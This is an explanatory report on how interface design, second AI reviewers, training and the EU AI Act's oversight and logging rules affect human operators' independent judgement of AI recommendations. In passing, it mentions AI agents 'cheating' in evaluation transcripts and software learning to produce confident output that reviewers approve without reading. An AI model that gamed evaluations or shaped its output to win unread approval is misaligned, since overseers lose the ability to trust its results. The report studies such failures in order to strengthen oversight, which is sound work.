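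### What a second AI adds, and what it shares

A second AI can read more data and try more analyses than a person can. In the immigration study, Claude Code tried an average of 53 versions of the statistical model in each run under the neutral prompt, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of the human teams. More versions do not always mean more variety, since about a third of Claude Code's models matched another on all 174 choices that the researchers recorded. In transcript analysis, the equivalent would be reading all 5,000 runs instead of 200, or counting the results under five definitions of cheating instead of one.

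Another AI can also repeat a calculation with little effort. Alizadeh and colleagues asked both agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from an earlier immigration study. With the original code, the agents matched the published results and found a misprint, a coefficient marked with two significance stars when its statistic justified only one. Without the code, Claude Code reproduced fewer than 1% of the results exactly, even when it had a description of the statistical model. A mismatch didn't prove that the original was wrong, because several choices were undocumented, such as how to treat a code for "no answer" in the income data.

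But two AI agents may tend to make similar choices, even if they come from rival companies. Alizadeh and colleagues compared models by the share of choices they had in common. The typical overlap was 0.55 between Claude Code and Codex, compared with 0.45 between human teams, 0.45 between Codex and humans, and 0.38 between Claude Code and humans. Both agents also left Eastern Europe out of the data more often than the human teams did.

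The systems may also share their inputs. If a second AI receives the same 200 transcripts, hidden metadata and definition of cheating, it can correct a misreading but won't find what the query left out. Many evaluators could repeat such an omission, since more than 25 organisations, including AI companies and independent safety groups, have used Docent, according to Transluce.

Suppose two AI readers check 1,000 runs for cheating, and each misses 20 of the 100 runs that contain it. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss the same run in only about four cases. Now suppose ten of the 100 runs used a method that the readers' shared definition of cheating leaves out. Both readers will miss those ten, and if each also misses ten of the other 90 at random, there will be about 11 runs that both miss. A third reader with the same definition would still miss the ten.

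An evaluator can make the second analysis more independent by giving another company's model the question and raw transcripts, withholding the first report, and letting the model choose its own sample and definition of cheating. The evaluator may learn more from comparing the two definitions than from comparing the two totals. Adding runs with known cheating would help measure what both analyses miss, if whoever writes those runs doesn't rely on the same definition.

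Finding the ten runs by reading transcripts at random would be slow, because a person would have to read about 260 of the 1,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Reading the definition and asking what kinds of cheating it leaves out would be much quicker.

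## Which designs help operators keep their judgement?

A second AI reader can repeat the first one's omissions, so a human operator still has to notice them. Most designs tried so far either make the operator think before she sees the software's answer or make that answer easier to check. But a design can also make her more accurate simply by getting her to follow good software more often. This may be useful, but it isn't independent judgement, and she may follow the software just as readily when it is wrong.

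### Answering before the software does

Cognitive forcing is a design that slows the operator down to make her think before she accepts a suggestion. The console in the mail-forwarding case could hide its grade until she has entered her own, disable the "accept" button for thirty seconds, or show a checklist first.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing designs in a 2021 study. According to Communications of the ACM, they recruited 200 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. When a simulated AI gave deliberately wrong suggestions, participants did better with forcing designs than with explanations, but they disliked the forcing designs. Operators tend to rush through steps they dislike, and typing a random first answer does not protect their judgement.

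A good design helps operators reject more wrong suggestions without also rejecting more right ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated numbers from images. Everyone answered alone first, then answered again after seeing a language model's advice, modified by one of three interventions against over-reliance. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at relying on the advice when they should. In some settings, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

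### Why ask for a first answer if people switch anyway?

In the farm trial, analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when their agent disagreed. Stating a view therefore doesn't guarantee that an analyst will keep it, which seems to count against recording an answer first.

But the trial can't show whether stating a view first helps, because the analysts chose when to do so. The published figures imply that the agent's effect was about 25 points smaller when analysts spoke first, but people probably speak first when they already have a firm opinion, and they would have been harder to sway anyway.

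Mentioning a preference in a chat is also a much weaker step than entering an answer and a reason before any advice appears. Cognitive forcing is meant to help people reject wrong advice, but no switch in the farm trial was a mistake. A proper test would randomly assign half the analysts to record a choice before seeing advice and include some bad advice.

Even if every analyst changed their view after talking to the agent, a record of their first view would still be useful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend recording a view first, partly because it leaves an audit trail. If the cooperative's manager sees that the analyst chose yield per unit of cost, then changed to yield per hectare after talking to the agent, he knows which choice to ask about.

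### Explanations that are cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when checking them is easier than doing the task alone. Spatola (2026) describes the same condition in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, and adds that people also need a good reason to look for mistakes.

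Suppose the software grades one incident in ten wrongly, and an operator would spend ten minutes to avoid a wrong grade. Checking is then worth at most one minute per incident, even if it catches every error. She will read an explanation that takes 20 seconds to verify but skip one that takes five minutes. If the software improves to one wrong grade in a hundred, the limit drops to six seconds. In the epidemic experiment, reading a post took only a moment, so explanations could save almost no time.

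Explanations can also do harm. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, a recommendation lowered the response criterion most when it came with an explanation. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people relied on easy checks that didn't settle the question. Experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A link to the one record that would prove the grade wrong is more useful than a paragraph of reasons for the grade.

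### Comparable cases without the suspected cause

Software often ranks possible causes by correlation, which can send an analyst after the wrong one. Suppose a company has 800 accounts for office staff and 200 for frequent travellers, and 100 of the travellers use a new remote-access tool. Attackers have taken over 1% of the office accounts and 10% of the travellers' accounts, and the rate for travellers is the same with or without the tool. Software that ignores travel could still rank the tool as a likely cause, because attackers have taken over 10% of the accounts with it and only 2% of the others, most of which belong to office staff.

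Counterfactual guidance builds this comparison into the ranking. Wang, Borland and Gotz (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, start with the cases that have the suspected cause. Their software then finds an equally large group that lacks it but is otherwise as similar as possible, and treats everyone else as the remainder. It scores the suspected cause as

score = ½ [*D*ₛ + √(*D*ₛ × *D*ᵣ)]

where *D*ₛ is the difference between the chosen cases and the similar group, and *D*ᵣ is the difference between the chosen cases and the remainder. If *D*ₛ is 0.04 and *D*ᵣ is 0.64, the score is only 0.10, because people who resemble the chosen cases have nearly the same outcomes. If both are 0.64, so is the score.

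The researchers tested the method on 20 people aged 19 to 30 with some experience of data analysis. Participants searched an artificial health dataset for the five strongest causes of mortality risk, which the researchers had set. Half had a list of variables ranked by correlation, and half had one ranked by the counterfactual score. On average, the counterfactual group found 1.4 more of the five causes and made 8.7 fewer attempts with wrong variables. They took about as long as the correlation group and were no more confident.

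That is a large gain, but the data made the test too easy in one respect. The researchers acknowledge that the data didn't allow for confounders, which are outside factors such as travel that affect both the suspected cause and the outcome. Confounders are the main reason to want this kind of guidance. The ranking also may not explain the whole gain, because only the counterfactual group's chart showed the similar cases separately.

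The formula can also mislead, because it measures *D* by pairing every case in one group with every case in the other and averaging how much the pairs differ. Two groups with the same distribution of outcomes can therefore score well above zero if outcomes vary within each group. With rare yes-or-no outcomes, the ranking can reverse. If attackers take over 10% of accounts in both groups, 18% of pairs differ, compared with 10.8% if they take over 10% in one group and 1% in the other. The formula would give a harmless tool a higher *D* than one that made a takeover ten times as likely. The study used only continuous variables, where this may matter less, but a security console should compare the two rates directly.

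Better guidance doesn't by itself make anyone more independent, because a participant who copied the top five variables from a more accurate list would also have scored higher. The design protects judgement when the operator sees the matched cases and can decide whether they are a fair comparison, for example by checking whether the travellers without the tool went to the same countries.

### Showing operators what they haven't opened

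Wall and colleagues have studied displays that show analysts their own exploration history. In the mail-forwarding case, a strip along the side of the screen might show that the operator has opened all five laptop records and all three mail records, but none of the four records about other accounts. The strip addresses errors of omission, which a better grade for the first account would not prevent. It takes up little space and doesn't recommend an answer.

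The strip has the same weaknesses as an activity log, since it counts clicks and operators may add pointless ones if managers make it a target. It also leaves out records the software never collected. Uneven attention is often right, since an operator who studies the suspicious account and ignores the office printer has probably used her time well. A useful trial would randomly assign operators to work with or without the strip and compare how often each group finds a second compromised account, rather than how evenly they click.

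### A rough signal in place of an exact score

Removing information can improve decisions if people misuse it. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists reviewed real loan applications with the outcomes hidden and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Depending on the condition, they saw no AI signal, the AI's exact estimate of the chance of repayment, or only whether that estimate was above a threshold.

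Specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate with a threshold of 50% than with the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than without AI. They decided about 7% faster than with the exact score. Thresholds of 30% and 70% worked less well, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the gain.

Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying. The specialist notices that he has just changed jobs, lowers her estimate and refuses the loan. But the AI had already taken the job change into account, so she has counted it twice. If she sees only "above 50%", she is more likely to approve him because that group includes applicants with much better chances.

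This works by making people follow the software. In the experiment, the specialists knew nothing about repayment that the AI didn't, so the best strategy was to follow it every time. By Dreyfuss and Hoong's measure, the 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between the specialists' decisions and ideal ones. They would have gained another 6 points by always doing what the signal implied.

An operator who has information of her own needs the exact score. Suppose the employee's manager confirms that she is on holiday in the country where the sign-in came from, which divides the odds of an attack by four. A software score of 60% should fall to about 27%, and a score of 95% to about 83%. If the operator suspends accounts only when she is at least 80% sure, she should suspend only the account that scored 95%. If the console shows only "above 50%" for both, and 80% of such incidents are attacks, she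 will estimate 50% for each and suspend neither.

### Hints, direct answers and later reliance

A design can help operators with the current case but leave them less able to handle later ones. The claim that direct answers have this effect comes from *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024), which compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. Spatola's 2026 article reports that formats offering direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made people less able to detect even obvious errors.

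Other studies have found similar results. In a study of fake news described by the MIT Media Lab, people who had worked with an AI became 15% worse at spotting fakes without it than they had been beforehand, although about a quarter felt they had improved. MIT News reports that people did better alone later if the AI had asked guiding questions, even when the questions slowed them down at first. ConsumerAffairs' *Could AI be making it harder to think for yourself?* describes a study in which people did worse at solving problems unaided after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI help with maths and reading. Hints and clarification seemed to do less harm than direct answers, but if people chose which kind of help to ask for, those who wanted hints may already have been keener to learn.

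Letting operators choose when to see advice, which Mitchell and colleagues include among their proposals, may lead them to rely on it too much. INSEAD Knowledge reports on a randomised trial in which chess students who received tips only at moments chosen by the platform improved by 64% over 12 weeks, while those who could also press a button for help at any time improved by 30%. The students with the button knew they were relying on it too much but went on using it more. Experienced operators aren't students, and the trial measured learning rather than the quality of any one decision. Still, operators could quickly get into the habit of pressing a "show grade" button before doing anything else.

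### Do the eight criteria for good guidance protect independence?

*A Heuristic Approach for Dual Expert/End-User Evaluation of Guidance in Visual Analytics* (Ceneda, Collins and colleagues, 2023) provides a checklist of eight criteria for judging guidance, drawn from the literature and revised after 25 researchers commented. The last column gives an assessment of each criterion against the evidence on independent judgement.

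| Criterion | Guidance meets it when | Does it protect independence? |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | The amount of help suits the situation | Only if the help can drop to nothing |
| Adaptive | Suggestions reflect the user's preferences, habits and task | It can do the opposite, by repeating what she already favours |
| Visible | She can tell suggestions from the rest of the display and see whether guidance is on | A little |
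| Controllable | She can switch it off, ask for alternatives and undo what she accepted | Yes, if she uses the controls |
| Explainable | She can understand a suggestion and how the software produced it | Only if she can also check it |
| Expressive | The wording and symbols suit the purpose | It prevents misreading, but little else |
| Timely | Help arrives on time and only when she needs it | It depends on whether she has formed a view yet |
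| Relevant | It leads towards her goal and helps her avoid errors | Partly, if it includes alternatives |

The method turns these criteria into 18 design rules for experts and 27 statements for users, who rate each statement from 1 to 7. A few of these rules and statements concern independence. One rule is to help users explore all the alternatives when several actions are possible, and one statement is about whether they could compare suggestions without applying them.

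Most of the statements in Ceneda and colleagues' questionnaire, such as "I could trust the guidance" and "The guidance did not disturb my workflow", measure whether the guidance was pleasant and useful. None covers whether the user formed her own view or rejected a bad suggestion. An operator who unknowingly accepted every wrong grade could give the software full marks, while one who had to enter her own answer first would probably rate it lower for disturbing her workflow. They designed it to measure how effective guidance is for its users, and it is a sensible way to find out why people dislike a tool. A company that wants to protect judgement should also count how many planted errors its operators catch.

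### Keeping people able to do the job

A well-designed screen won't help an operator who has forgotten how to recognise an attack. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents wears away the skills that supervision needs, because people who mostly approve the software's work get little practice at doing it themselves. They ran no experiment of their own. Their proposals for employers vary a good deal in how much evidence supports them:

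| Measure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Recording a view before seeing the agent's | Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing designs, mostly over a short period |
| Planting known errors in the agent's output | An established way to measure vigilance; using a miss to trigger a break or retraining is a proposal |
| Regular work without AI | A proposal; studies have found a loss of unaided skill, which isn't a test of this remedy |
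| Training people to read AI output critically and notice when their attention slips | A proposal; earlier research on similar training is discouraging |
| Breaks, job rotation and shared shifts | Proposals based on research into fatigue and automation |
| Keeping reviewers separate from people who gain from approval, and dropping volume targets | Proposals about incentives |
| Tracking whether reviewers stop asking for information as the stakes rise | A new idea, untested |
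| Tracking whether the agent's style changes as reviewers tire | A new idea, untested |

Dreyfuss and Hoong reviewed earlier work and report that most studies found training against biases ineffective unless it was very extensive, such as a whole course in statistics, and that any benefit was limited to the subject people had trained on. An hour of slides about automation bias is therefore unlikely to achieve much. Practice on real incidents is more likely to help, because it is in the operator's own subject.

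That practice can add errors on the incidents operators handle alone. At the invented company, operators were right 74% of the time with the software and 65% without it, so if they handle 100 of every 1,000 incidents alone, they will get about nine more wrong. A gain of one percentage point in their accuracy on the other 900 would offset those errors. Without that gain, the company accepts more errors in exchange for protection against an outage or a bad update that nobody would notice.

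Breaks, rotation and separate reviewers have the advantage of not depending on tired people to notice that they are tired. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop: if a company trains its software on approvals, careless approvals will teach the software to produce whatever people approve without reading, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Microsoft already retrains weekly on analysts' grades, the kind of data that could create such a loop.

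A sceptic could argue that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she must authorise as it works. The difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people can't adapt. Some of their evidence for decline is also weak, since they cite a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post alongside published research. The least burdensome proposals, such as dropping volume targets for reviewers, are reasonable to adopt while the question remains open.

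### One redesigned screen

If extra steps add 20 seconds to each decision, as hypothesis-driven support did in Benk and Miller's experiment, 200 incidents take over an hour longer. The company could therefore keep the ordinary screen for most alerts and use a slower one for about 20 incidents a shift, including the forwarded mail. It could choose some of these because a mistake would be serious and others at random.

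1. **The alerts appear in time order, without a grade or a summary.** The wording is plain, such as "sign-in from a new country". In the word puzzles, people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say yes. The case for time order is weaker, but with only a dozen alerts the operator can read them all.
2. **She enters a provisional grade and one thing that would change her mind.** She writes "probably an attack, unless the rule came from her own laptop". Buçinca and colleagues' results support making her think first. The second question is one of the prompts that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and its value here is a guess.
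3. **The software lists evidence for and against each explanation.** It still shows no grade. This kind of support reduced agreement with a wrong model in the house-price experiment.
4. **A panel shows comparable cases.** Among employees who signed in from abroad, 3% created an outside forwarding rule. Among similar employees who stayed at home, 3% did too, so the foreign sign-in tells her less than she thought. The evidence for this feature is the 20-person study with artificial data.
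5. **A strip shows which groups of records she hasn't opened.** She sees that she has looked at only one account and searches for others that sent mail to the same address. This step is here because it addresses omissions, and the company should test whether it finds any.
6. **The software's grade appears, with its exact score and a link to the record that would most quickly prove it wrong.** The score stays exact because she can phone the employee, which the software can't do. The link follows from the finding that explanations help when they are cheap to check.
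7. **If she changes her grade, the file keeps both versions and the record that persuaded her.** Few analysts in the farm trial mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, so a reviewer can't rely on people to volunteer this later.
8. **In one of these incidents each shift, the grade never appears.** She decides alone, and a colleague checks the result before anyone closes the case. This gives her regular practice, which remains an untested remedy. It also gives the company about 200 unaided decisions a year from each full-time operator, enough to notice a large decline in her skill.

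## What do laws and regulators expect of the human overseer?

The company with the redesigned screen added its extra steps by choice. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The articles on oversight set out what both must enable the operator to do, but give her no duties of her own.

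These duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include policing and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices (Annex I). An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 without changing the core requirements. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives a later date of August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities, so some police software could go without these safeguards for years.

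### What the provider must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the amended text, which requires a provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. The provider can build them in, for example by hiding the system's grade until the operator has entered her own, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

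As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseer to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

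The second item describes guided investigation software well, but awareness is weak protection. Many analysts in the farm trial seem not to have noticed their agent's influence, and breast-screening software could mislead even readers who distrusted it. A provider might claim to meet the requirement with a warning on the login page. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, identifies problems with enforcing the awareness requirement and argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An operator who has 30 seconds per case because her employer cut the night shift will probably accept more wrong grades, however carefully the provider worded the warning.

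The requirement also addresses only excessive trust in the system. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes research on excessive distrust as well. In one experiment, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, even though these had up to twice the error rate. A warning about automation bias could therefore lead operators to override more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

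The article's opening requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" is a stronger basis for protecting judgement. A regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that operators catch planted errors, but the article sets no test or pass mark.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as searching camera footage for a face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, unless EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. Two people who see the same match with the same score are still exposed to the same influence, like the colleagues who both read the A-first list.

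### What the deployer must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk covered by the AI Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

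"Support" could include enough time to read the evidence, but the article gives no figure for workload and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A manager who gives an operator the right to override the system but assigns them 400 cases a day could therefore claim to have complied, and a regulator would have to argue that the right was useless in practice.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes a case like this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland's employment service sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

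### Which investigation tools are high-risk?

In policing, the answer depends on the tool's intended use. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives examples:

| What the software does for the police | Status |
|---|---|
| Assesses whether an informant or witness is credible | High-risk |
| Checks whether someone has altered a photo or recording | High-risk |
| Singles out possible suspects from witness descriptions and personal data | High-risk |
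| Points out similar break-in methods in recent thefts | Outside the category |
| Compares marks on a bullet with a database | Outside the category |
| Enhances images or recovers data from devices | Outside the category |
| Indexes and tags financial documents before a reliability check | Exempt, as a narrow or preparatory task |
| Pre-sorts convictions and probation reports into a case file | Exempt, as a preparatory task |

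A tool that falls outside one high-risk category can still be high-risk under another, such as biometrics. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also state that their examples are not exhaustive.

The Commission leaves out the break-in and bullet tools because they find patterns or search files without judging whether evidence is reliable. That distinction makes sense if the main danger is a wrong verdict from the machine, but it works less well when the way a tool presents evidence influences the operator. In the twelve-item example, sorting the file was enough to change the operator's conclusion. The Commission partly recognises this, because it exempts sorting evidence into categories only if the sorting doesn't affect the assessment of reliability. Without an experiment, providers may find it hard to show that they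 meet this condition.

Most of the operators in the experiments above would get little help from these rules. A clinician's software may count as high-risk if it is part of a regulated medical device. A security console at a private company doesn't fit the policing examples, although software that evaluates employees' conduct might fall under worker management. The farm analysis and the transcript tools match none of the listed uses.

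### Twelve assumptions about oversight

The EDPS paper lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed. It offers practical advice rather than a legal interpretation. The table puts the assumptions in shorter words:

| Subject | Assumption | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The system will work in the expected conditions | Real conditions differ, as when road markings are missing |
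| Technology | It will hand unusual cases to a person | It may have no means of doing so |
| Interaction | Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Suggestions frame the choices |
| Interaction | A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | She may accept an output because a machine produced it |
| Interaction | Operators have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences of an override |
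| Interaction | People and machines do better together | They can combine their weaknesses |
| Interaction | Operators have the means to override | The controls may be slow or unclear |
| Interaction | Explanations improve oversight | They can make a wrong answer look sound |
| Interaction | Oversight can make up for a faulty system | Trained people miss subtle faults |
| Behaviour | Operators know what to do | Nobody has told them when to step in |
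| Behaviour | They are able to do it | They may be distracted, or have to take over in an emergency |
| Behaviour | They have the right intentions | Their targets may reward speed |

These assumptions are unsafe to rely on, but they are sometimes true. Physicians in the sepsis experiment did far better than the software's single recommendation would have done alone. Later in the paper, the EDPS also recommends explanations, while warning that they can increase over-reliance. Many of the paper's examples are well-known failures, which show how oversight can fail but not how often.

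The last assumption goes beyond what Articles 14 and 26 mention. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, staff could check automated debt notices, but management set targets for the number issued. The EDPS also cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. Training them to recognise automation bias would not solve the problem, because they may be doing what they think their employer wants.

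The EDPS advises deployers to treat a system as if it made the decisions itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in a December 2023 ruling on credit scores produced by the German company SCHUFA. The case concerned the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Barot, bank employees formally decided on each loan but systematically relied on the score, so the court treated the score as an automated decision. The law's restrictions may therefore still apply to a company even if a person approves the output.

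Barot's review compares five ways of combining a person with a system, and Barot prefers two. In the first, the person thinks first and then sees an alternative. In the second, the person and the system decide separately and a third party settles disagreements, ideally without knowing who gave which answer. The second option would suit the forwarded-mail case if a colleague was free to help. Both options are much less useful if the first person has already made up her mind and looks only for confirmation.

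The review also describes doctors whose diagnoses depended on the quality of the advice they received, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed the advice because they hadn't yet formed a view, rather than because they deferred to machines. If so, asking overseers for their own answer before they see the advice would be a better remedy than telling them to beware of AI, which wouldn't address the cause.

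### Does the power to adjust a recommendation help?

Article 14 emphasises the power to override. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested a mild form of this power in an experiment summarised in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from other people.

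The researchers selected human estimates that almost matched the model's and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. When participants had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions.

Being able to adjust the software's predictions made participants more willing to use it, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Participants were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and they tended to make smaller changes when they did.

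One possible reason is that they couldn't see those mistakes. Suppose a girl's profile suggests an average result, but she comes near the top. The model predicts an average score, and a student who reads the same profile will probably find that prediction reasonable. Only someone who knew more about her, such as her teacher, would have reason to raise the estimate.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about professional oversight, because its participants were students with little information to go on. Sele and Chugunova expect results to depend on the overseer's expertise, the system's reliability and the overseer's access to the system's inputs. A security operator who can phone the employee can get information that the software lacks, but an official who sees only a score and an "override" button is in much the same position as the students.

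### Who takes the blame?

Madeleine Elish argues that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame to protect the technology as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The EDPS quotes her comparison, in which this protection comes "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The operator has little real control but is the most visible person when something goes wrong. Elish adds that many systems need people to take over suddenly in an emergency, which people are bad at doing.

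Blame can also make an operator's judgement worse. Suppose she must choose between two grades for an incident, and her manager blames her for every wrong override but for only one in five wrong grades she accepts. To minimise blame, she should override only when she is more than 83% sure that the software is wrong. If the manager treated both mistakes equally, the threshold would be 50%.

Organisations should still name a responsible person, because someone has to be able to restore an innocent employee's account immediately, without waiting for an inquiry into the software's design. The researcher Johannes Walter describes the ability to intervene or overrule as the most basic form of oversight in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, though he warns against treating it as a cure-all. If nobody has that authority, the operator can blame the software, the provider can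 blame how the company used it, and the employee has nobody to appeal to.

The two positions are compatible if an overseer who can reverse a decision isn't solely to blame for it. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that she was too distracted to act in time, and that Uber's system had done too little to make sure she was paying attention. Barot similarly concludes that the deployer and the designer must share responsibility for decisions made jointly by people and software.

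In the mail-forwarding case, the operator should answer for closing the incident if she had the alerts and the time to read them but chose not to. The provider has more to explain if the software had put the decisive alert in another incident, and so does the operator's manager if he allowed 20 seconds per case. An investigator needs to know what was on her screen to tell these situations apart.

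### Could a reviewer reconstruct the screen?

An ordinary log might record that the software's output was "false positive" and that the operator confirmed it at 02:14. The entry would be the same whether she saw the grade before the alerts or after them. To reconstruct what she was shown, a reviewer would need:

- the version and settings of the software at that moment, including anything it had learned from her earlier actions;
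- the available alerts, with their order and grouping, and those the software left out;
- the exact wording of the summary, grade, score and reasons;
- when each of these appeared, and what she opened;
- her first and final answers, and whether she could still change the outcome.

The AI Act doesn't explicitly require most of this. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and follow its performance after sale. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the period of use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. That list doesn't mention the order of the candidates or the scores on the screen.

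A provider could still need such records to show that oversight worked. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty yet fail to show that effective oversight was possible. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further, arguing that Article 12 itself requires records of more than system events when people and AI share high-risk work. Its proposed record covers changes of authority, when a person checked the system, and who made the final decision. This is one interpretation of a broadly worded article. A reviewer would also need a record of how the software presented information to the analyst.

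Current compliance tools seem to check for less. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), an AI system that checks documents for gaps, looks for the input, output, time and operator in logs, but has no field for what the screen displayed. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logging system could trace each call to a language model but identified only the organisation using it, not the individual overseer. Adding names would have meant changing the login system and might have created privacy problems. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several AI agents are involved, the records may be stored in different places, so that no single log covers the whole decision.

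Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. A defendant could easily challenge evidence after that. By then the provider may have retrained the model several times, so running the old case through the current software could produce a different screen. A company can save storage by keeping only the inputs and the exact software version, if it can redraw the screen from them. If a language model wrote the summary, the company should keep the text itself, because the same model may word it differently next time.
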